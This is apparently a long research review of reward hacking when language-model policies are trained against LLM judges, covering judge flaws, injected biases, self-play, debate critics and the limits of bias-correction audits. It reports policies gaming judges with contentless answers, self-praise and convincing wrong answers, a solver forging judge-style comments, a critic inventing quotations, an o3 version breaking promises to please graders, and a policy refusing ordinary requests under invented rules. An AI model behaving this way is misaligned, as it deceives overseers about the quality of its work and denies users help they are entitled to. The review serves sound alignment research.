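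The false-positive rate was still a good guide to whether a policy would exploit a flaw at all. Across the 24 runs with the four main judges, it separated exploited from unexploited flaws with an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.974 for exposure. The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide, with an AUC of only 0.379. The policy tended to exploit the more accurate judges, though with only four judges that may be a coincidence.

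The results also help explain what happened with the two DeepSeek verifiers among Lyu and colleagues' judges. The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate than the original on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%). However, it accepted two kinds of contentless answer on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one. In that run, the planted shares had given the original's weak spots enough exposure for the policy to exploit them.

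Six further runs tested the product more directly, using only two kinds of planted answer, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In four runs, the policy produced the kind that was exploited first 3.6 to 5.6 times as often as the other kind, although the judge accepted it less often. In the other two, the judge accepted the kind that was exploited first three times as often, although the policy produced it less often. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw would be exploited first in all six runs. The exploitation came earlier than predicted, at about two thirds of the forecast step, but still within the wide range that the researchers had set beforehand.

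A policy may later switch from the first flaw it exploits to another. In three of the four runs where the flaw exploited first had the lower false-positive rate, the rival flaw had replaced it by step 300. GRPO compares each answer with others in its group, so once most of the group uses the first exploit, only an answer that the judge accepts more often can earn an above-average reward. Exposure therefore predicts which flaw the policy exploits early in training. Over a longer run, the policy can still switch to the flaw that the judge accepts most often, provided it keeps producing answers with that flaw.

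### Why hard prompts are riskier

Policies exploited the judges only on hard problems, which the original model had solved in one or two of eight attempts. They never did so on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. If the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets an adjusted reward of

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

An accepted answer gets 2.47 if it is the only one of the eight that the judge accepts, and 0.54 if the judge accepts six. (The formula uses the sample standard deviation.) Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones, so an accepted exploit counted for about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one.

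Easy problems also offer less to gain from cheating. If the judge accepts 64% of a policy's ordinary answers and 60% of its contentless ones, the contentless answers receive less reward than average, and training makes them rarer. Some flaws with exposures of up to 9.4 therefore never spread on easy problems, although an exposure of 1.92 was enough on hard ones. Accounting for the judge's average acceptance rate raised the AUC from 0.974 to 0.993. However, the mix of sources differed between the hard and easy problems, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

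### Blocking one flaw

Lyu and colleagues simulated a developer's attempt to fix a flaw in the judge. In each of four runs, they added a rule that rejected one kind of answer, and they recorded a prediction before the run started. In two of the runs, the rule blocked the flaw with the highest false-positive rate in the audit. This didn't help, because the policy had been exploiting a different flaw and did so again.

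In the other two runs, the rule blocked the flaw that the policy had exploited first, and the policy exploited another one only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Exposure predicted the first exploited flaw in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the run where exposure predicted the wrong flaw, the judge accepted the predicted kind of answer 30% of the time and the policy's ordinary answers 26% of the time, so the policy had little to gain from switching to that kind of answer. These runs do not settle whether debiasing moves a policy onto another proxy, because a rule that rejects contentless answers is simpler than a correction for a feature that good answers also have, such as length.

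The main limit of these experiments is that the researchers planted the flaws. When they planted none, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy exploited nothing in 300 steps. The main runs that showed exploitation started from only three versions of the policy. The detectors covered only known kinds of answer, and a larger model could find others.

Newer judges vary widely. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted one kind of contentless answer on 85% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 kinds on at most 1.5%. A threshold of 1.92, taken from the four main judges, correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs with the other three judges. This is encouraging, but all nine runs used the same three starting policies.

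### A known bias added to a clean judge

Anyone who reads a contentless answer can see that it failed. Self-praise or a favoured format can appear in a good answer, so a rising score may reflect better work, the bias or both. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two by adding a bias on purpose. Their testbed, CHERRL, calculates the reward as

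$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

where *J*_clean is an ordinary judge's rubric score and *b* is 1 if a second judge finds the chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The constant *α*, usually 0.5, sets the size of the bonus. The researchers record both parts, so they can see when the reward rises because of the bonus alone. "Clean" means only that the score has no added bias, since this judge is a language model too and has biases of its own.

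Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on health questions, rewarding one of four features in each run: particular words, a fixed format, phrases that bless the user, or self-praise. In six of the eight combinations of task and feature, the model learned the shortcut while its clean score stalled or fell. Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478, depending on the run.

The researchers link this timing to how often the feature occurred in successful answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. They measure this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 when the feature is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. For example, if a feature appears in 5% of successful answers and 9% of unsuccessful ones, the ratio is (0.05/0.95)/(0.09/0.91), or 0.53.

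| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

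The policy mostly adopted features with higher odds ratios sooner, likely because rewarding good answers also reinforces the features they already contain. This evidence is only suggestive because there were just six runs. The odds ratio also leaves out how common a feature is, which should matter too if Lyu and colleagues are right. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy never exploited the other two combinations because it so rarely produced the features.

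Once exploitation begins, a shortcut seems to spread faster the more easily the policy can produce it. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required format in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%. The format was also the only shortcut that spread slowly after exploitation began.

Training with the biased judges lowered the policy's score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, from 31.7 to between 23.7 and 27.3, while training with the clean judge raised it to 33.3. On Arena-Hard, however, where an LLM judge compares answers, the policy that had learned self-praise scored 10.5 and the cleanly trained one 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge rewards some of the same features as the biased judges, in which case the benchmark can't serve as an independent check.

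### Wrong answers that convince other judges too

A policy can also fool a judge with answers that look like honest attempts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied self-play, in which one model writes several answers to a question, judges them without an answer key, and then trains to prefer those it accepted over those it rejected. Zhou kept an answer key hidden from both the model and the training process, and used it only to measure how far the judge's pass rate exceeded the true accuracy:

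$$\text{gap} = \text{pass rate} - \text{accuracy}$$

On grade-school maths problems, self-play raised the judge's pass rate for a Qwen3-4B model from 72% to 94%, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 20%. This widened the gap between pass rate and accuracy to 74 percentage points. In a control run, Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key. The gap changed by less than 1 point and accuracy rose by 3 points, so the judge's verdicts, rather than the training method, caused the inflation.

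The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, because the judge cannot wrongly accept an answer that is right. At 20% accuracy, the gap can be at most 80 points. Zhou kept accuracy low by making the model answer without step-by-step reasoning. When the model could reason, it was right 76% to 88% of the time, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. This result and the GRPO runs on hard problems both suggest that a judge is most at risk of being exploited when the policy usually fails.

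The wrong answers also fooled judges that were not used in the training. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the training runs.

| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44 | 55 |

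The answers that fooled the judge became shorter on average. They were tidy attempts with an arithmetic mistake and no distinctive phrase for a filter to catch. Using the unanimous verdict of the three judges as the training reward did not help either. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which took no part in that training, rose from 56% to 85%.

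The gap can widen even when the policy's weights don't change. In a coding test, Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each problem and keep the one it judged best. Compared with taking a single program, this widened the gap from 20 to 59 points but raised the share of chosen programs that worked only from 27% to 29%. Self-play does not always cause inflation. With Gemma 3 12B, the pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs, but the other two showed no inflation.

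Zhou's judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. It accepted 1.2% of them this way, compared with 72% when it was told to recompute the answer and reject the proposed one if unsure. The same model can solve about 93% of these problems, but seeing a proposed solution seems to make it more likely to agree. In a training run where the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, although the policy's accuracy did not improve.

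This remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem and a final answer that can be compared exactly. On the coding problems, writing its own solution first made Qwen3-1.7B a worse judge, because most of its solutions were wrong. A judge that solves 93% of problems can supply nearly all of the reference answers itself. Developers need more help where the policy is better than the judge, or where there is no single right answer, as with an essay.

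### Judges that reason before scoring

For open-ended tasks, developers can let the judge reason at length before it gives a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes a better training signal. The gold measure was another language model, gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores. Some judges gave a score directly, and others first learned to imitate the large model's reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies against these judges with GRPO and had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers.

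Judges with and without reasoning performed similarly on a fixed test set. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more (α = 0.88) than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning did (0.86). In training, however, most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the highest possible score from their judge while their gold scores fell, and using a larger judge only delayed this. With reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, and they climbed steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

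The researchers then inspected about 100 answers from a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B. It consistently refused ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on personal habits, justified each refusal with an invented rule, and added an assessment that declared the refusal correct. The high gold scores therefore did not reflect quality, because the policy had learned to exploit the gold measure too. The researchers added warnings about this behaviour to the instructions for gpt-oss-120b, but the model still failed to detect it.

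The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. In creative writing, this policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons, more often than Gemini 2.5 did, but it scored only 39% on difficult general prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, reached 91% in creative writing and 86% on the difficult prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. This second policy had learned to invent extra requirements that its own answer met, and to praise itself repeatedly. The policies based on the other two models did not do as well on this benchmark, so the strategy does not work equally well from every starting model.

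Reasoning alone did not produce the high gold scores. When judges learned to reason without imitating gpt-oss-120b, the policies trained with them still scored high with the training judge and low on the gold measure, as they did with non-reasoning judges. Detailed rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised a non-reasoning judge's agreement from 0.88 to 0.90, but its policies still failed in the same way. More reasoning did help, as judges that wrote about 980 tokens per verdict led to higher gold scores than those that wrote 200 or 43. One explanation is that a judge that imitates the gold measure's reasoning in detail also inherits its blind spots, so an answer that fools the judge will also fool the gold measure. The experiment cannot show whether reasoning judges also improve real quality earlier in training, because no people rated the answers.

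A policy can also learn to do whatever it believes its grader rewards, without relying on any particular flaw. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training. The model broke a promise 87% of the time when it had learned that graders reward finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that they reward honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

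### Adding a critic to the training

In debate training, a critic argues against each answer before the judge decides. The judge then needs to follow an argument about a mistake, which may be easier than finding the mistake or solving the problem. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on competition maths. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training.

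The same policy wrote a solution as the solver and a short attack on that solution as the critic. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, the researchers trained one group of policies without a critic and one policy with the answer key.

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments that looked like the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and the judge's written evaluations had shrunk from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth stayed near its starting level for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

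| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key, a gain of only 2.1 points. The paper acknowledges that its estimate of a 99.9% chance that the difference is real is too confident, because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The stability matters more, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and need a method that does no harm if they train for too long.

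The comparison is based on three runs without a critic, four runs with a critic and one run with the answer key. The runs with a critic also used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions, so slower learning may explain part of the delay in exploitation.

The critic helped even when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge's verdicts were least reliable without a critic, more reliable with one, and most reliable when the solver could also reply. With the standard judge, letting the solver reply made no difference. Simpler changes did not help. Policies learned to exploit the judge faster when it compared two solutions than when it scored one. Asking the solver for short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and in preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn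 was no better than no critic.

The critic can exploit the judge as well. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton with the same title as the paper, reports that accuracy collapsed in those runs. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

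Even with the limits, the critic raised trivial objections and used capital letters for emphasis, and with the weakened judge it made up quotations from the solution. Telling it to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because it got more reward when the judge rejected them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider a dishonest critic acceptable as long as the solver improves, because developers discard the critic after training. They also suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it.

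A critic may be less useful if it knows no more than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tested debate without training, found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling good answers from bad and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Kenton and colleagues warn that on tasks without a checkable answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

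## Why can a fixed test set not show that a bias is gone?

Developers usually check a bias correction on an audit set, a fixed collection of answers such as the pairs in RewardBench or RM-Bench. Other models wrote those answers before the correction existed. A policy trained against the corrected judge writes new answers, and training pushes them towards whatever that judge now scores highly. The correction can therefore fail on these new answers even if it worked on the audit set.

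Suppose a reward model adds one point per 100 words up to 300 words and nothing after that. The audit set has three equally good answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, which score 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting one point per 100 words gives all three a score of 0, so the length bias seems to be gone. But if the policy tends to write 300 to 500 words, the correction creates a bias towards shorter answers. Answers of 300, 400 and 500 words all scored 3 before the correction, and score 0, −1 and −2 after it. Lamparth and colleagues cite a measurement in which a real, uncorrected reward model's score levelled off beyond about 100 tokens.

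### Why the corrected feature passes its own audit

Many corrections estimate how strongly a score depends on a feature and subtract that amount. Lamparth and colleagues call this dependence the score's linear reliance and define it by a least-squares fit:

$$g = \left(E_{\text{audit}}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\right)^{-1} E_{\text{audit}}[\Phi \tilde{R}]$$

Here $\tilde{R}$ is the judge's score, Φ is the list of features, such as length and confident tone, and *E*_audit is the average over the audit set. The entry *gᵢ* is the number of points that the fit attributes to one unit of feature *i* when the other features stay the same. The correction subtracts that part:

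$$M(\tilde{R}) = \tilde{R} - g_i \phi_i$$

The best fit to the corrected score is the old fit without the term for feature *i*. On the audit set, the reliance on that feature is therefore exactly zero, and the reliance on every other feature is unchanged. This holds for any score and any feature, including one that actually improves answers. Measuring the reliance again on the same audit set only confirms that the developer did the subtraction correctly. Fresh answers of the same kind would also give a result close to zero, so holding back part of the audit set doesn't solve the problem.

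The coefficients that measure a reward model's reliance on a feature depend on the answers used to estimate them. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward model whose score depended on both length and the square of length. The estimated reliance on length was 1.0 on an audit set of average length, and −1.4 on a set whose answers were 1.5 standard deviations shorter. With the same reward model and starting policy, the correction based on the first estimate lowered true quality after optimisation, while the correction based on the second raised it.

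### One audit, four outcomes

A richer audit might seem to be the answer. Imagine an evaluator who knows the original score, the corrected score, every feature and even the true quality *R* of each audit answer. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is still not enough. For any KL penalty β, they construct four starting policies for which the audit data have the same joint distribution,

$$P_{\text{audit}}\left(\tilde{R},\, M(\tilde{R}),\, R,\, \Phi\right),$$

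but optimisation against the corrected score leads to four different outcomes: clean success, contaminated success (quality rises but another proxy moves too), bias substitution (another proxy moves without a gain in quality) and overcorrection (quality falls and no other proxy moves). Every statistic computed from the audit data, such as ranking accuracy or a win rate on those answers, is the same in all four cases.

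The proof uses a small example in which each answer has three features, which can stand for length (*y*₁), confident tone (*y*₂) and true quality (*y*₃). The judge's score is *y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃, although only *y*₃ matters. On the audit set the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so the judge's reliance on each is 1, and correcting for length leaves a score of *y*₂ + *y*₃.

The starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ. For a score *cᵀy*, the usual formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives another normal distribution with the same covariance and mean Σ*c*/β. The correction changes *c* from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 1), so the mean shifts by the first column of Σ, divided by −β:

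$$\Delta_{\text{tone}} = -\frac{\Sigma_{12}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\Sigma_{13}}{\beta}$$

Σ₁₂ is the correlation between length and confident tone in the starting policy's answers, and Σ₁₃ is the correlation between length and quality. The audit set contains neither number, because its answers come from somewhere else. With β = 1, the four policies are:

| Length and tone (Σ₁₂) | Length and quality (Σ₁₃) | Change in tone | Change in quality | Outcome |
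|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the first row, the policy's longer answers tend to be worse, so removing the reward for length helps. In the last row they tend to be better, and the same correction does harm. (The full proof cuts the distributions off at a distant limit, because the theorem requires bounded scores. The zeros remain exact and the other signs stay the same if the limit is far enough out.)

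The third row is an odd example of substitution because confident tone falls, but Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another proxy, in either direction. If Σ₁₂ is −0.5 instead, the policy's shorter answers are the more confident ones, so tone rises by 0.5, and quality still falls. The audit data do not change, so the argument also covers ordinary substitution, in which the other proxy rises.

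The theorem applies to the accuracy scores of RewardBench and RM-Bench, and would still apply if those benchmarks included more answers or more kinds of bias. It does not apply to AlpacaEval or Arena, which evaluate answers from the finished policy. But their overall rankings don't show which other features changed, so they cannot distinguish a clean success from a contaminated one.

Ranking accuracy also misses changes in the spread of the scores, which can affect training even when the starting policy is fixed. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged, but under a KL penalty it has the same effect as halving β, so the policy moves further from its starting point. Subtracting a feature usually changes the spread too. GRPO largely avoids the problem because its normalisation cancels any uniform rescaling.

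### What is enough to tell the outcomes apart

Lamparth and colleagues also prove a positive result. Let π be the policy optimised against the original score and π′ the one optimised against the corrected score. The evaluator measures two kinds of change on the answers these policies write:

$$\Delta_j = E_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - E_{\pi}[\phi_j], \qquad \Delta J = E_{\pi'}[R] - E_{\pi}[R]$$

The first is the change in each proxy *j* that the correction did not target, and the second is the change in true quality. Together they determine which outcome occurred. The outcomes are defined by these same quantities, so the proof is short and mostly checks that the categories do not overlap. An evaluator needs only these averages, but has to compute them from policy outputs.

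The theorem assumes that scores, quality and features are bounded on the starting policy's answers, so that the averages exist. It also assumes that no feature is an exact linear combination of the others on the audit set, and that one feature of almost any audit answer can be changed while the others stay fixed. This last condition can fail for features that are counts, since a five-word answer has no room for twenty exclamation marks.

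Two further requirements are harder to meet. The evaluator needs a list of the features that do not affect quality, because a feature missing from the list can change without anyone noticing. The evaluator also needs a gold measure that still works on policy outputs. A language model may not be good enough for this, as Liu and colleagues found when their policy learned to fool gpt-oss-120b. Because the theorem uses averages, it also misses changes that cancel out, such as half the answers becoming more confident and half less.

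An audit set can stand in for policy outputs only when its answers come from the starting policy and β is known. The evaluator can then reweight the answers with the KL-penalty formula to estimate what the optimised policy would write. This works badly when optimisation favours answers that the starting policy rarely produces. If the starting policy writes a certain kind of answer once in 10,000 attempts, an audit set of 1,000 answers will probably contain none of that kind, and reweighting cannot add them.

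### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

A fixed test can also mislead by mixing different prompts together. Best-of-*n* and GRPO only ever compare answers to the same prompt, but evaluators often calculate one correlation over all answers to all prompts. This made-up example has two prompts with three answers each:

| Prompt | Words | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 9 |
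| A | 200 | 2 | 6 |
| A | 300 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 300 | 13 | 13 |
| B | 400 | 14 | 10 |
| B | 500 | 15 | 7 |

Across all six answers, the original score has a correlation of 0.85 with length and rises by 4 points per 100 words. Most of this slope comes from the difference between the prompts, because prompt B gets longer answers and higher scores. Within each prompt, the score rises by only 1 point per 100 words. The correction removes the pooled slope by subtracting 4 points for every 100 words above 300 and adding 4 for every 100 words below. The pooled correlation is now 0, but within each prompt the score falls by 3 points per 100 words, so best-of-3 picks the shortest answer instead of the longest.

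Huang and colleagues fit their length calibration curve in this pooled way, using the length and score of every answer regardless of prompt. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the calibration on five reward models. For each of 512 open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval and 807 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, Llama 3.2 1B wrote 64 answers, and each reward model picked the best one with and without the calibration.

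On AlpacaEval, the average strength of the pooled correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so the calibration worked by that measure. The table shows the correlation within prompts and the quality of the chosen answers. The win rate compares answers chosen with the calibrated scores against those chosen with the original scores, so 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval: within-prompt correlation | AlpacaEval: win rate | GSM8K: within-prompt correlation | GSM8K: accuracy |
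|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| RewardBench 2 Llama 8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

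The calibration worked as intended for the old DeBERTa model, which had a strong length bias within prompts. The four newer models had much weaker length biases. After calibration, all four preferred shorter answers on AlpacaEval, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original length preference, whichever direction that was. On GSM8K, all four preferred longer answers more strongly than before. The directions probably differ because harder maths problems get longer answers and lower scores. This would make the pooled slope negative, so subtracting it would add a reward for length.

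The effects on quality were mixed and mostly small. Two of the five AlpacaEval win rates were significantly below 50% and two significantly above. The largest loss was 3.6 points of accuracy on GSM8K. The win rate is an imperfect measure because it adjusts only partly for length, so a change in the length of the chosen answers can affect it. Lamparth and colleagues used one fixed calibration strength and did not measure other proxies, so the two losses on AlpacaEval could be either overcorrection or bias substitution.

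A second correction did better. It compares a reward model's activations for long and short answers to the same prompt, then removes the direction that separates them. On AlpacaEval, this moved the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five models and gave win rates of 51.5% to 54.4% for four of them. The fifth, the RewardBench 2 model, fell to 46.2%, a worse result than with the calibration. Three of the re-test's authors also developed this method, so an independent comparison would be useful. Still, its advantage makes sense because it learns from differences within prompts.

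The same distinction matters for judging whether a judge is accurate. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena on a scale of 0 to 100. Over all answers, the scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider good enough to use. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27. Landesberg then measured how much of the possible gain the judge achieved:

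$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's pick} - \text{quality of random pick}}{\text{quality of best answer} - \text{quality of random pick}}$$

The recovery was 21.0%. The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Most of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. By these figures, agreement within prompts contributes only √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06, of the overall correlation of 0.47. The rest comes from agreement about which prompts tend to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

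The judge also produced many ties. It used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same one in 66.5% of pairs. If four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge scores them all the same, the selection is random and the expected quality is 0.74. When GPT-5 compared two answers directly instead of scoring each one, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% on a set of 7,000 pairs, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. These results are for choosing between two answers, and the set included 500 easy pairs, so a choice among four would probably gain less.

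Recovery was low partly because the answers were so similar. Two of the four came from the same model with the same instructions, and a third came from that model with different instructions. Landesberg took the reference scores from an existing dataset without checking them against new human labels. The experiment involved no training, but it shows that a judge can have a respectable correlation on a fixed set and still make poor choices, even before a policy starts adapting to it.

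### What 30 correction papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues checked 30 published papers on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough of the measurements needed to establish a clean success.

| Papers | Effect on the quality of policy outputs | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fell in at least one setting | Changes in other proxies |
| 12 | Rose | Changes in a stated list of other proxies |
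| 13 | Not measured, or not separated from other effects | Both |

For two of the five papers in the first row, the evidence of harm comes only from the re-test. These papers propose the calibration and the method that removes an activation direction, and both methods improved quality in other settings. A third paper added a length penalty to training on preference pairs, and in one setting its policy's win rate on summaries fell from about 56% to about 45%. The original paper describes the drop as not statistically significant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. In a fourth paper, a policy trained on preference data balanced for length won 25% of comparisons against the uncorrected policy and lost 45%.

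The 12 papers in the second row come closest. They tested answers from trained policies or best-of-*n* and found improvements, but most tracked no other feature. Three reported length, and one of these also reported refusals. Best-of-*n* chose refusals to harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 points more often with that paper's method than without it, at every *n* tested. Differences that small may not matter, but the other papers did not report whether anything similar happened.

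An improvement on one benchmark does not rule out harm, since the policy may have become worse in ways that benchmark does not measure. When Lamparth and colleagues trained with a length penalty, accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions dropped. None of the 30 papers measured how confident the policy outputs sounded, although reward models tend to give higher scores to confident answers and a length penalty discourages hedging, which makes answers longer.

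The 13 papers in the last row include *Patterning in Practice*, whose reweighted reward model relied less on style when tested on RM-Bench. Its researchers did not train a policy on the new scores, so the effect on policy outputs is unknown. The same is true of several methods that reduce a correlation to nearly zero on a fixed set. Some of these corrections may well have succeeded completely. The survey shows only that their published evidence doesn't rule out other outcomes.

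### How often do audits mislead?

The impossibility theorem is an existence result. Lamparth and colleagues chose the four starting policies to make the audit uninformative, and real policies may rarely differ from an audit set in this way. If length, tone and quality are related similarly in a policy's responses and in the audit set, the audit may predict the outcome quite well, but the theorem doesn't give the probability that it will.

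Some experiments have compared audit scores with the results of optimisation. In the most systematic one that Lamparth and colleagues found, researchers trained ten reward models on preference data with different amounts of label noise and optimised a policy against each. They then used the other reward models to judge each policy. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results for best-of-*n* and 0.61 for PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. Adding more answers per prompt to the audit raised the correlation by only about 0.05. Audits were clearly informative, but reward models with similar accuracy still produced quite different policies.

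A smaller comparison from 2024 suggests the opposite. Of four reward models, the one with the highest RewardBench score (79.8) produced the policy with the lowest average on other benchmarks, and one that scored 73.6 produced the policy with the highest. The two averages were only 1.2 points apart and came from single runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Both experiments compare whole reward models, which differ in overall accuracy. The narrower question for a developer who has just corrected a bias is whether the corrected reward model will train a better policy than the original. The re-test comes closest to estimating that. On AlpacaEval, the same calibration made the chosen answers better for two reward models, worse for two, and neither better nor worse for one, and the near-zero pooled correlation did not indicate which models would get which result.

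## How does a list of proxies registered in advance reveal a shift?

A registered proxy list contains the features, measures and thresholds that researchers fix and time-stamp before optimising a policy. They then train one policy against the original judge and another against the debiased one, and measure every listed feature in both policies' answers. If a feature that the correction did not target differs by more than the registered tolerance, the policy has shifted in an unintended way. The researchers also recorded in advance how such a shift affects the verdict, so they cannot explain it away later.

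### Why the list has to come first

Suppose a correction for length changes no other feature, and a researcher tests 20 independent features for a change, each at the usual 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A critic who can pick the feature after seeing the results will therefore usually find an apparent shift even when there is no real one. The developer of the correction may be tempted to hide real shifts. If 4 of the 20 features really moved, the developer can publish an accurate table of the other 16, and readers can't tell it from a table of 16 features chosen beforehand.

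Researchers can also choose how to measure a feature. They could measure confident tone by the probability a model states for its answer, the number of hedging phrases it uses, or another model's rating. With three measures, four saved versions of the policy and two strengths of optimisation, this one feature produces 24 results to choose from. Choosing between even two results can raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 9.75%. Naboulsi (2026) admits in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* to coding the stage of training in two ways in an early draft and reporting whichever gave a significant result. The final version therefore requires both to be significant.

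Registration doesn't forbid exploring. Researchers can still report a feature they noticed later, as long as they label it as a later discovery.

### What goes into the plan

In the plan, researchers first record the bias they are targeting and the exact correction. For every other feature, they record a measure, an expected direction and a tolerance. Code is best for features a program can count, such as headings or hedging phrases, because anyone can rerun it. For flattery or emotional tone, they need a rubric, and they have to name the model that applies it, its version and its prompt. Recording an expected direction lets them test their explanation of the shift. For example, a length penalty discourages hedging, so they might predict that confidence will rise. If it falls instead, the policy has still drifted, but their explanation is probably wrong.

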